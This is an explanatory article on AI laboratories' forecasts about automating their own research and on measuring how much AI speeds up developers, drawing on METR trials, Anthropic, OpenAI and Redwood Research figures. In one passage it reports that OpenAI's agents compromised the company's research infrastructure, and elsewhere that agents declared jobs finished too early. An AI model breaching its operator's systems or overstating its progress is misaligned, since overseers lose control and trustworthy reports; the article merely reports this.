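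## What have AI laboratories predicted about automating their own work, and what happened?

Leaders of AI companies have been forecasting when AI would automate their companies' work since at least July 2023. That month, OpenAI set out to build an automated alignment researcher, an AI that would study how to make other AI systems do what people intend. The table lists eight of the best-known forecasts. By December 2026, the predicted dates for four of them had arrived.

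| Made | Forecaster | Wording | Due | Criteria given at the time | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI | Solve the core problems of alignment "in four years", starting with an automated researcher | July 2027 | None | Not yet due; team dissolved in 2024 |
| January 2025 | Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | "Probably in 2025", an AI that is "a sort of mid-level engineer" | December 2025 | None | Disputable |
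| March 2025 | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | "AI is writing 90 percent of the code" | June to September 2025 | A number, but not whose code | Missed |
| March 2025 | Dario Amodei | AI "may" by then be "writing essentially all of the code" | March 2026 | None | Not reached at Anthropic by May 2026 |
| March 2025 | Anthropic | "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027" | Early 2027 | A description, but no test | Not yet due |
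| October 2025 | OpenAI | "plausible" that it has an "intern-level AI research assistant" | September 2026 | None | Declared met by OpenAI |
| October 2025 | OpenAI | "plausible" that it has a "legitimate AI researcher" | March 2028 | None | Not yet due |
| January 2026 | Dario Amodei | AI might do "most, maybe all" of a software engineer's work in 6 to 12 months | July 2026 to January 2027 | None | Not yet due at the outer limit |

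### Ninety percent of whose code?

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in an interview that AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months. He was less certain that it would be writing "essentially all of the code" within a year, saying only that this "may" happen. He also expected programmers to keep specifying what a program should do and making the overall design decisions.

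Amodei didn't say whose code he meant. Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, assumed he meant Anthropic's own, which is the easiest version of the forecast to meet. In October 2025, a little over seven months after the interview, Greenblatt concluded in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* that the forecast had probably failed. He estimated that AI wrote about half of the lines that Anthropic's staff merged into a shared codebase. A minority of teams had reached about 90%.

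AI's share of the code depends heavily on what counts as code. Suppose an engineer merges 200 lines in a day, half of them written by AI, and has AI write another 1,800 lines of scripts that are run once and discarded. AI has written 50% of the merged code but 95% of all the code. Greenblatt thought that Anthropic's share would be closer to 90% than to 50% if one counted all code that was at all useful, but he doubted that most listeners had understood Amodei that way.

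Greenblatt relied partly on private conversations with Anthropic's staff, so his readers could not verify the 50% figure. Data the company released later make it plausible. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic put the share of merged code written by its model Claude in the low single digits before February 2025 and above 80% in May 2026. If the share rose steadily from 3% to 80% over those 15 months, it would have been about 44% in October 2025.

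If Amodei meant all professional programming, his forecast was much further off. Even Google, which builds its own coding models, said in 2026 that 75% of its new code came from AI.

Amodei nevertheless claimed success. In September 2025 he said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of Anthropic's code. He later told Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether that meant 90% of all its code, Amodei replied that it was true of many teams but not uniformly. Journalists mostly reported the first answer. Amodei's claims bothered Greenblatt more than the missed date did, because Anthropic wants the public to trust what it reports about the abilities and dangers of its systems, and its chief executive had been careless about a fairly simple number he had an incentive to exaggerate.

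Greenblatt also tried to score the forecast. He interpreted "three to six months" as a median of 4.5 months, with about a 65% chance of success within six, and guessed that it would actually take 9 to 15 months. That implies a slip ratio between 2.0 and 3.3. He estimated that he would have beaten Amodei by a little over one bit on the logarithmic score, which means he would have given failure a probability of slightly more than 70%. He had expected the forecast to fail, but he chose that probability after the deadline, so the score is weak evidence that he is the better forecaster.

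The figures for 2026 suggest that the true delay was near the long end of his range. Anthropic's leaders have estimated that Claude writes 90% or more of the company's code, but that estimate includes scripts and experiments. The published figure of "more than 80%" covers only merged code and probably understates Claude's share, because Anthropic's tracking has gaps and some of the remaining lines came from other automatic tools. If Claude wrote 82 of every 100 merged lines, other automatic tools produced 9 and people typed 9, then Claude wrote 90% of the 91 lines that came from either Claude or people. Anthropic may therefore have reached Amodei's 90% around May 2026, after 14 months. That would be a slip ratio of 2.3 against his outer limit of six months.

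The share of code written by AI rose more slowly than Amodei expected, but Claude took over some of the design decisions he had expected people to keep making. By June 2026, Anthropic reported that its engineers could give Claude a loosely specified problem and let it choose the method. For example, an engineer might say only that the network slows down under heavy load, and Claude would decide how to investigate.

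### From writing code to replacing engineers

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, went further in January 2025, saying on Joe Rogan's podcast that Meta and other companies would probably have an AI that year that could effectively be a mid-level engineer. A mid-level engineer does much more than write code, and most companies would expect one to take on a project lasting weeks with little supervision.

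For most of 2025 this forecast looked clearly wrong. In October, Andrej Karpathy, a well-known programmer and a co-founder of OpenAI, called AI agents "slop" and thought they would need another decade. Two months later he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, attributes the change mainly to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. In December, tens of thousands of programmers found that they could leave a substantial project to an agent without expecting it to fail in the first few minutes.

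On a generous reading, Zuckerberg's forecast therefore came true with weeks to spare, though at a rival company. A stricter reading would require the AI to do everything a mid-level engineer does, and it couldn't. Even in spring 2026, Greenblatt found that agents tended to declare a job finished too early and lose sight of the bigger picture, and that a person who knew little about the project could often spot their mistakes. Without criteria, we can't choose between these readings. But the episode is a reason not to dismiss a forecast just because nothing has happened two months before its deadline.

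Amodei said at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026 that AI might be six to twelve months away from doing most, maybe all, of what software engineers do from start to finish. The forecast period ends in January 2027.

The "most" in Amodei's forecast may already be true at Anthropic. In May 2026, Claude succeeded in 76% of work sessions on the most open-ended coding problems, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judged the sessions and counted one as a success only if the agent had clearly done the job without needing correction. "All" is much harder to defend, because in the same report Anthropic described large gaps in Claude's judgement about which goals to pursue and said that its engineers' review of code had become a new bottleneck. Engineers who spend the day reviewing Claude's work are still doing software engineering, so whether the forecast has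 come true depends on how much of the job one considers reviewing to be.

### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI is the only one of these companies to have said it met a dated goal by the deadline. It made the claim on 6 September 2026, and Sam Altman repeated it at the company's developer conference on 29 September (Constantin, 2026, *‘We now have an AI research intern’*).

The definition OpenAI published that day covers well-defined tasks of up to a few days, with people directing the work. Before the deadline, Heaven had described the planned intern, in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, as a system that could independently handle tasks that would take a person a few days. The article drew on an interview with Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. If it reflects what he had in mind, OpenAI kept the task length but dropped the requirement that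 the system work independently.

The most quoted figure in the announcement is the 3.1 agent-workdays that OpenAI's research staff used for every human workday in mid-August. OpenAI calculated agent-workdays by dividing the total hours that agents ran by eight. Before June, that total was lower than the hours its people worked. The ratio measures effort, so an agent that spends eight hours on a dead end adds a full workday. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) nevertheless described it as more than three days of research output per human day. *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (Jungco, 2026) warned readers not to treat it as three extra researchers' worth of work.

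Success rates are more relevant to the definition. OpenAI had a program classify its researchers' sessions with agents, estimate how long each task would have taken a person, and judge whether the agent succeeded. Success rates generally rose from January to July 2026, but people helped with over half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours.

This means that even if the agents succeeded at every such task, they completed fewer than half without help. If they succeeded at 60%, they completed fewer than 30% without help. These are averages over half a year of rapid improvement, so the rate of unaided success may have been higher by September. Interventions also vary, since answering one question about file names helps much less than finding the bug.

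The definition requires tasks of a few days, perhaps 24 working hours, but the longest tasks for which the announcement's text gives a figure are four to eight hours long. OpenAI also charted success by task length, but left out sessions whose outcome was uncertain. This could make the agents look more successful than they were, since it is often hard to tell whether a long piece of research has succeeded. In the literal sense, a system "can" carry out tasks lasting days if it has done so only a few times.

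Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) complained that OpenAI had set the goal, defined it, taken the measurements and published the assessment itself. It suggested tracking instead whether OpenAI releases better models faster than before. That would be a better measure of research progress but a poor test of this goal, because buying more chips can also speed up releases.

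Some evidence from outside OpenAI supports the claim. Greenblatt, who has no reason to help the company, built his own system for running publicly available Anthropic models on AI safety research. He described the results in spring 2026 in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE stands for software engineering). On fairly straightforward projects, the system completed tasks that would take an unaided person between a day and a few weeks. It often made poor choices about what was worth doing, and he compensated by having it do the work more thoroughly than a person would. If an outsider could get these results from public models in spring, OpenAI could plausibly get similar results from unreleased models by September.

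OpenAI probably met the goal it defined, and its slip ratio is about 1. It hasn't shown that it built the independent intern that Heaven described. Anyone who planned in October 2025 for an assistant that needs supervision got one on time, but an assistant that can complete whole projects unsupervised has not yet arrived.

OpenAI reported "strong progress" towards the automated researcher it wants to have by March 2028. When Pachocki first announced the date, he said that the company "absolutely may be quite wrong". OpenAI now describes a researcher that can work "under human supervision", so it could narrow its goal in the same way. Pachocki told Heaven that he didn't expect systems to be as smart as people in all ways by 2028, but argued that they could transform research without that.

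OpenAI may also choose to miss the date for safety reasons. In July 2026, it paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks after discovering that its agents had compromised its own research infrastructure. In a September essay that Kahn quotes, Pachocki hoped that voluntary slowdowns would "become commonplace" until companies agreed on safety standards. A slowdown chosen for safety isn't a planning error, but the October 2025 forecast didn't include an exception for one. Such restrictions can also delay work less than they appear to. When OpenAI tightened security around its new Astra model in August, the computing power used for this kind of training on Astra fell by 59%, but researchers moved enough of the training to other models to make up for about 85% of the drop.

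### "Powerful AI" by early 2027

Anthropic was vaguest about probability in its most ambitious forecast. In March 2025, the company sent recommendations to the White House for the government's AI plan, and it described the forecast's timing differently in that document and in its blog post about it. Greenblatt compared the wordings in a piece that Redwood Research published in November 2025.

| Statement | Wording | Probability it suggests |
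|---|---|---|
| Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* | "could come as early as 2026", but might take much longer | Anything above zero |
| Submission to the White House, March 2025 | "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" | Perhaps 25% or more |
| Blog post about the submission | "we expect" it "in late 2026 or early 2027" | Above 50% |

The blog post attributed its forecast to Amodei's essay, although he had made a much weaker claim. Greenblatt settled on 50% as a fair interpretation. Jack Clark, another Anthropic founder, had confirmed in September 2025 that the company still held roughly this view.

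Amodei defines "powerful AI" as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It can do anything a person can do at a computer and can work alone on tasks that take hours, days or weeks. A company could run millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. Greenblatt reasoned that millions of such researchers could run nearly all of an AI laboratory's research without people. He therefore proposed to count the forecast as wrong if AI obviously can't do this, or comparable work elsewhere in the economy, by the start of July 2027. He put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at 6%.

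To test the forecast before 2027, Greenblatt worked backwards from it. He took an existing scenario of rapid AI progress, compressed it so that powerful AI arrived in March 2027, and listed what AI would have to do along the way. Anthropic didn't write these checkpoints and might have expected a later, sharper jump.

| Month | Needed for powerful AI in March 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Usually completes engineering tasks that take a day | Claude Opus 4.6 had a 12-hour time horizon on a public test |
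| June 2026 | Usually completes tasks that take two weeks | Best models had horizons of about 12 to 24 hours |
| September 2026 | Usually completes tasks that take many months | OpenAI's staff had helped with over half of the successful 4-to-8-hour tasks |
| December 2026 | Does all research engineering | No laboratory had announced this by early December |

The time horizons come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and measure the length of task that a model completes 50% of the time. Greenblatt guessed that horizons on a laboratory's own engineering work would be about half as long as METR's, because real work is messier than test questions. By that estimate, the best models in mid-2026 had a horizon of 6 to 12 hours on a laboratory's own tasks. The checkpoint for that date was two weeks, or 80 working hours, which is about 7 to 13 times as long.

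Progress was nevertheless faster than Greenblatt had expected. In November 2025, he had extrapolated METR's trend to a 16-hour horizon by the end of 2026. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its Mythos Preview model had already reached at least 16 hours, the most METR's tasks could measure. He was further off about large programming jobs whose results a computer can easily check. He had expected time horizons on these to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, but by March 2026 he estimated they were about 20 times as long. In his own trials, agents completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on very large software projects.

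He attributes this to the agents' ability to correct themselves. An agent that can write tests for its program can run them, see what fails and try again, so one bad decision rarely ruins the project. This is harder in most AI research, where a test means an expensive training run or someone has to judge whether an idea is interesting.

In spring 2026, Greenblatt raised his estimate of the chance that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. His estimate is still far from Anthropic's forecast. He had written in November that even if AI passed the June checkpoint, he would raise his estimate for early 2027 only to about 15%.

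Amodei's wording became more cautious. In January, Amodei (2026) wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that powerful AI "could be as little as 1–2 years away", though it could also be "considerably further out". His October 2024 essay had put the earliest date at 2026, and fifteen months later it was 2027, so the shortest wait he thought possible had hardly changed. But he was very confident about the longer run. In a passage quoted by Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he wrote that if the exponential trend continued, it couldn't be more than a few years before AI was better than people at essentially everything.

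By June 2026, Anthropic no longer gave a year for the last step in its timeline of AI development, in which AI systems build their own successors. Its report dated that step "20XX?". The company expected AI to handle tasks lasting days in 2026 and weeks in 2027 if the trend held. In September, CEO Dario Amodei called the pace of progress a warning sign "that we need to slow down", according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI*.

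AI now meets parts of his definition of powerful AI. His examples included proving unsolved theorems and writing difficult programs from scratch. AI has since settled famous open problems in mathematics, and Claude has written a C compiler almost entirely by itself. Many experts would probably have called this powerful AI if they had seen these results in 2024.

The clearest evidence against an early 2027 date comes from a test of models' research judgement. Anthropic took 129 moments from research sessions in which one of its researchers had chosen a direction that turned out badly, and asked its models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. Selecting moments when the researcher had chosen badly made that choice easier to improve on. On 127 other moments,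 when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. A system that ran a laboratory would also have to match researchers' good decisions.

Wiblin gives further reasons to be careful with METR's results. METR uses the working times of people who are new to the code, and someone who knew it well might finish some tasks in a tenth of the time. By METR's rule of thumb, a 50% success rate means that AI always completes about a third of the tasks, sometimes completes another third and never completes the rest. More attempts help only with the middle third, so a laboratory without people could not complete the last third.

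This evidence makes Anthropic's forecast unlikely to come true on time, but it doesn't show how late it will be. A forecast that was off by one year would still be impressive for an event this unusual. Concluding in July 2027 that the whole idea was wrong would be a mistake, like a city giving up on driverless taxis when Argo closed.

### The automated alignment researcher

OpenAI's first dated plan for automating research ended too early to show whether it would have worked. In July 2023 the company announced a new team, led by its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and by Jan Leike, to solve within four years the main technical problems of controlling AI much smarter than people. The team planned first to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, and OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. In May 2024 both leaders resigned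 and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had been struggling to get computing power.

The four years end in July 2027. The original forecast depended on a team and a budget, and those conditions were not met, as happened with the American fusion plan of 1976. But OpenAI controlled both conditions and took the resources away itself, so it has less excuse than the fusion physicists, whose government cut their funding.

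Some of the planned work happened anyway. One of the team's main questions was whether a weak AI could supervise a stronger one, and in April 2026 Anthropic gave that problem to a group of Claude agents. Anthropic scored each method from 0% (the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor) to 100% (it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers). Two human researchers had reached 23% in about a week. The agents reached 97% in 800 hours of combined work, with about $18,000 in computing costs.

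The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rule. The method also didn't transfer well to models of the size Anthropic sells. The agents fall far short of a human-level alignment researcher, but they did far more than sceptics of the 2023 plan could have expected within three years.

OpenAI now thinks its planned AI researcher could also do alignment research. If it arrives in March 2028, the first step of the 2023 plan will have taken 56 months. The plan allowed 48 months for both that step and solving the alignment problem, so the slip ratio would be at least about 1.2.

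### Four results are worth fewer than four

Four of these forecasts have come due. Two were Amodei's. One of them clearly failed, and the other failed if judged by merged code, though he had said only that it "may" happen. The other two, Zuckerberg's engineer and OpenAI's intern, could each be judged a success or a failure, so between none and two of the four came true on time. Readers would adjust the laboratories' other forecasts very differently for a success rate of 0% than for one of 50%.

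The four results also depend on each other. Amodei made two of the forecasts in the same answer, and all of them concern coding agents to some extent. If Claude Opus 4.5 had appeared six months earlier, several would probably have turned out better together. Statisticians estimate the effective size of a sample in which every pair of results has the same correlation r as

n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

With four forecasts and an invented correlation of 0.5, this gives 4/2.5 = 1.6, so the record contains about as much information as one or two independent forecasts. The next two years will add several results, but these will also be correlated, because they would all be affected if one training method suddenly improved or stopped working.

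The choice of forecasts is another problem, since these eight are well known because their authors are famous and their claims were striking. An engineering manager at the same companies may have made dozens of less publicized predictions about when a tool would be ready, which would be more useful for estimating a typical slip ratio. The companies that hold such records haven't published them.

### Why laboratories could predict GPT-4's loss

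AI laboratories have forecast one thing about their work extremely well. In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI described how it predicted the final loss of its GPT-4 model shortly after training began. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text, so lower is better. OpenAI had trained a series of much smaller models in the same way, using at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power, and fitted a curve to their results:

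L(C) = aC^b + c.

Here C is the computing power used in training, and c is a floor that the loss can't go below, however much computing is used. The exponent b is negative, so the loss falls towards the floor as C grows. GPT-4's final loss on a set of OpenAI's own code that it hadn't seen in training was almost exactly on the curve.

Such a forecast can be close even if its exponent is somewhat wrong, as an invented example shows. Suppose the loss cannot fall below a floor of 1.0, the largest small model has a loss of 1.80, and the exponent b is −0.15. With 10,000 times as much computing, the part of the loss above the floor shrinks from 0.80 to 0.80 × 10,000^(−0.15) = 0.20, so the forecast is 1.20. If the true exponent is −0.135, which is 10% smaller in size, the loss will be 1.23, and the forecast will still be within 3% of it.

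Predicting a date from the same curve is much harder than predicting the loss. Because the curve is flat, the loss changes little even when computing grows a lot, so a small error about the loss needed for a capability becomes a large error in the date. Suppose a laboratory believes that AI can do some kind of research once the loss reaches 1.20, but the true threshold is 1.15. The part of the loss above the floor has to fall from 0.20 to 0.15, which takes (0.20/0.15)^(1/0.15), or almost seven, times as much computing. If the laboratory triples the size of its training runs every year, the error delays the result by about 21 months.

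Nobody knows the threshold, or whether loss determines it at all. OpenAI did predict one ability, the share of short programming problems that GPT-4 would solve, using models trained with at most a thousandth of its computing power. The predictions were good for most groups of problems, although GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest ones. But a computer can check answers to those problems in seconds, and small models already solved some of them. OpenAI's GPT-4 report also describes a reasoning test on which models had been getting worse as they grew, until GPT-4 did very well. Someone who had extended the earlier trend would have predicted that GPT-4 would do even worse than the smaller models.

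The loss forecast also covered only a few months, and OpenAI had already decided how much computing to use. The forecast could be checked against a single number, and the result depended only on the training team. Forecasting when research will be automated requires estimating how much computing power a company can buy, what training methods it has yet to invent, how long its staff will take to trust the system and reorganise around it, and how much AI will speed up the remaining work. Laboratories have trouble measuring even the speedup they already have.

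## Can laboratory staff tell how much AI already speeds them up?

A forecast of when AI will automate research starts from a belief about how much it helps today. In 2026 Anthropic's staff reported that the company's Mythos Preview model made them about four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a median estimate of about four years until AI can do all of a laboratory's coding, which would fall to about 1.3 years if the fourfold gain were real.

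Using AI tools all day may not make people good judges of how much time they save. When researchers compared such estimates with measured times, the estimates were inaccurate.

### The 2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial at METR, the nonprofit that measures time horizons. METR recruited 16 experienced developers who had worked on their large open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed real tasks their projects needed, such as bug fixes, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for that task. The trial covered 246 tasks, which took two hours on average.

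The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, but it increased the time by 19%. After the trial, they still believed that AI had saved them 20%. Experts were even further off, with 34 economists predicting an average saving of 39% and 54 machine-learning experts, some from leading AI laboratories, predicting 38%. Both groups had read a detailed description of the trial and earned more for accurate answers.

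The developers were much better at predicting which jobs would take longest. The correlation between predicted and actual times was 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without it. Similarly, the students who forecast when they would submit their theses got the order of submission roughly right but the dates wrong. Developers who have fixed hundreds of bugs can tell a big one from a small one, but they don't fix the same bug both with and without AI, so ordinary experience doesn't give them the comparison they need to correct a mistaken belief about AI's effect on their speed.

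Screen recordings suggest where the time went. When developers could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing instructions for the AI, waiting for it and checking its output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code. Some found the work less tiring, which may have made it feel faster.

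The 19% figure is now out of date. It applies to developers who knew their code extremely well and used the tools of early 2025, and its confidence interval ran from 2% to 39%. The developers lost more time on the tasks they knew best, so AI may already have been saving time for people starting a small project or working on unfamiliar code.

The error in the developers' beliefs is more relevant today. A 20% time saving would have made them 1.25 times as fast, but they took 19% longer, which made them 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5.

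Test scores would have misled the developers too. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the models they used most, had a time horizon of about an hour, and many of the trial's tasks took about that long. METR (2025) re-examined 18 of the tasks and suggested that test scores mislead partly because automatic scoring misses some of what a project needs. An agent often got the main function right but left out documentation or tests, and a person then had to finish the work.

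### Developers who won't work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and collected data on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that AI cut working time by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the new ones. Both confidence intervals included zero. METR considered the estimates unreliable and thought the true savings were probably larger.

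The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without it. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason, and one completed none of the tasks assigned by coin flip to be done without AI. Another compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged more people.

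One participant avoided submitting tasks that would take 20 hours by hand and 2 hours with AI. Suppose a developer has eight 5-hour tasks, on which AI saves 10% of the time, and two 20-hour tasks, which AI cuts to 2 hours each. AI halves the total from 80 hours to 40, but if the developer submits only the eight smaller tasks, the trial will measure a saving of 10%.

Agents also made it hard to record working time, because developers often did something unrelated while an agent was running.

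*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* reanalyses the trial's data to look for larger speedups. The overall speedup was 6%, and estimates for different kinds of tasks and developers ranged from 5% to 25%. Under assumptions deliberately chosen to favour AI, the reanalysis estimates a speedup of about 20%. This is far less than the doubling that many technical workers reported in early 2026, though AI may have sped up tasks that developers didn't submit to the trial by more.

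Trials of this kind will probably get harder as AI improves, because the people who gain most from it will be the least willing to work without it. The trials also tend to test older tools than laboratories use, because laboratories often use new models in their own research before releasing them, as Toner and colleagues note. Outsiders therefore rely heavily on what staff say about themselves.

### Speed and value

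Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and company founders. It asked separately how much AI increased their speed (how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI) and the value of their work (how much more useful it was because of AI). The median estimate for speed was 3x. METR worded the value question in three different ways and got median estimates between 1.4x and 2x.

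One of METR's examples shows how speed can rise much more than value. Suppose a researcher spends a tenth of the week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Without AI, the same week's work would have taken

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 weeks,

so the researcher can truthfully report working 3.9 times as fast. But without AI, the researcher would never have built the website. If it is worth no more than whatever else the researcher would have done in those four hours, the value of the week's work hasn't changed at all.

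Even the value figures may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those with strong views about AI may have been more likely to do so. Seven respondents reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more value questions. METR could find public work by only two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

METR's staff gave lower estimates of value than any other group. They may have known about the 2025 trial and corrected for the error it revealed. Alternatively, they may have corrected too much, or their work may benefit less from AI. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation. If respondents overestimated their speedup by a factor of 1.5, as the developers in the trial did, the threefold speedup they reported was really twofold. Nobody has repeated that comparison with 2026 tools.

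An error in estimating the present gain carries over into a forecast. On one value question in the survey, the median respondent estimated a gain of 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times for March 2027. That is a cautious forecast of growth, at 25% in a year after an estimated rise of more than 50% the year before. But if the true gain in March 2026 was 1.4 times, the same growth would bring it to only 1.75 times by March 2027.

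### From lines of code to AI progress

AI can write more of the code without saving developers time. In the 2025 trial, developers using AI produced 47% more lines of code relative to the predicted size of the task, but took longer. Engineers at a company where AI writes 90% of the code may therefore be working much faster than they would without it, or slightly slower.

Timing a task is more informative, but the result depends on the task. According to The Decoder, Google said that its developers and AI agents completed a complicated code migration six times faster than would have been possible a year earlier. A company is likely to publicise the tasks that went best. The forum essay *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* describes a scenario in which people give AI the neat problems they can separate from the rest of their work. AI can speed up those problems a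 lot without changing the whole job much.

Amdahl's law gives the size of the difference. Suppose such problems make up 60% of research work, AI makes them five times faster, and the rest is unchanged. The whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (0.4 + 0.6/5) = 1 / 0.52 ≈ 1.9.

A researcher who thinks mainly of the tasks that AI helped with could sincerely report a fivefold gain. The unchanged work now takes up 77% of the researcher's time (0.4/0.52), so further improvements to the AI matter less. If AI sped up the other 60% of the original work tenfold, the overall speedup would rise only to 2.2. OpenAI expects a similar shift in its own research, with the tasks hardest to automate taking up more of researchers' effort and limiting progress. Chan and colleagues propose tracking how researchers divide their time, which could reveal this shift.

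The rest of the work may change too. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, cites data on 22,000 developers from Faros AI, which analyses software teams' records. By May 2026 individual developers were still getting more done, but code review time, bugs per developer and the incident rate had all grown several times faster than output. If extra checking increased the other 40% of the work in the example to 50% of the original total, the overall factor would fall from 1.9 to 1.6.

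Faster researchers still don't make AI progress equally fast, because experiments need computing power as well as people. Redwood Research uses a rough formula for progress in AI methods:

progress = S^0.55 × C^0.45.

S is how many times faster the staff work, and C is how many times more computing power they have for experiments. If staff become four times faster and computing power stays the same, progress in methods becomes 4^0.55, or about 2.15, times as fast. Redwood Research attributes about two thirds of AI progress to better methods and one third to larger training runs, which faster staff don't directly affect. The overall pace is then

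2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3 ≈ 1.77.

By the same calculation, the fivefold gain on selected tasks in the earlier example makes research work 1.9 times faster and AI progress about 1.3 times faster.

The exponents are one forecaster's judgement. Redwood Research considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible for staff speed, with the exponent for computing power making up the rest. Across that range, making staff four times as fast would make AI progress 1.3 to 2.1 times as fast.

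### Anthropic's staff surveys

Anthropic publishes a system card describing the abilities and risks of each major model. According to METR, the cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 included surveys of fewer than 20 staff, while the card for Mythos Preview reported a Slack poll of 130 people.

METR considers the twofold gain in its own survey consistent with what Anthropic's staff reported for Opus 4.6. They reported a fourfold gain for Mythos Preview. The newer model may well have helped more, but the two staff figures don't reliably show a trend because the sample had changed. Anthropic also hadn't published the question it asked in the Mythos poll, so outsiders couldn't check whether people were estimating the same thing.

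With 18 randomly chosen people, a 95% confidence interval for the median runs from about the fifth-lowest answer to the fifth-highest, which can be very wide. Asking 130 people narrows that range, but it doesn't correct the error if most of them make the same mistake, as the developers and the experts did in 2025.

"Four times as productive" can also mean several things. Redwood Research most wants to know how much faster everyone at the company would have to work without AI to get as much done as they do with it. Staff might instead have estimated how many times as many employees the company would need without AI, or how much longer last week's work would have taken without it. Having four times as many people is much less useful than having everyone work four times as fast, because more people have to coordinate and some steps can't start until others finish. METR suspects that Anthropic's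 respondents thought about the tasks they now do with AI, which would inflate their answers in the same way as in the website example.

Redwood Research itself guessed that Anthropic's staff were working as if they were about 1.55 times faster, or 1.75 times for research engineering alone. This is an outsider's low-confidence estimate, but it is far enough from 4 to change a forecast. By Redwood's formula, a factor of 1.55 makes AI progress about 1.2 times as fast, while a factor of 4 makes it about 1.8 times as fast. A milestone that would be five years away without AI's help would be 4.2 years away in the first case and 2.8 in the second, even if AI's help never increased.

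Anthropic doesn't seem to have treated the fourfold gain as a literal speedup of its whole staff. It estimated that doubling the pace of AI progress would require a productivity gain roughly ten times as large as the one it observed. If the fourfold gain were literal, staff would have to work 40 times as fast to double the pace, whereas by Redwood's formula about 5.3 times as fast would be enough. Anthropic may have a very different model of how research works, or it may regard the survey as a rough measure of enthusiasm. In either case, the figure of 4 is not a measured speedup that forecasters can put straight into a calculation.

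OpenAI's evidence about overall speed also depends partly on staff impressions. In September 2026 it published detailed figures on how much its researchers used agents, but it supported its broader conclusion by saying the figures matched many employees' sense that AI was meaningfully accelerating research.

These surveys might be more accurate if they asked different questions or different people. METR recommends asking about value instead of speed, and surveying managers or people who study productivity rather than the staff who do the work. Redwood Research would rather hear from employees who have thought carefully about the different definitions, even if they aren't typical of the company. Neither approach has yet been checked against measured working time at a laboratory.

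### Google DeepMind's two accounts

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) concluded that there was "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It found that AI was automating some parts of the work but that people remained involved.

Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times in an interview published on 29 November that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains and faster releases. Faridi (2026), in *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement*, reported that he also linked it to the laboratory's stronger position against its competitors.

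The two accounts can both be true, because the October finding is about whether research sped up, while Kavukcuoglu was explaining what contributed to the laboratory's progress. Suppose improvements are getting harder to find, and without AI the laboratory would have slowed to 80% of its earlier pace. If AI makes research 1.25 times faster, the pace returns to 100%. The laboratory then finds no acceleration, although a fifth of its progress depends on AI. Nobody outside the company knows whether this happened, but the October finding alone can't rule it out.

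Kavukcuoglu's remark about faster releases is weaker evidence of faster research. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, but that they were variants with different trade-offs between speed and depth. A company can release several versions of one generation quickly without making discoveries any faster. Faisal also notes that Kavukcuoglu did not go as far as claiming that the process runs by itself.

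The company's coding figures fit the October finding. The News International reported that the share of code changes in which AI did at least about three quarters of the work rose from 44% in April to 91% in September, but about 88% of changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from people. Despite this increase, the laboratory found no significant change in the overall pace of research.

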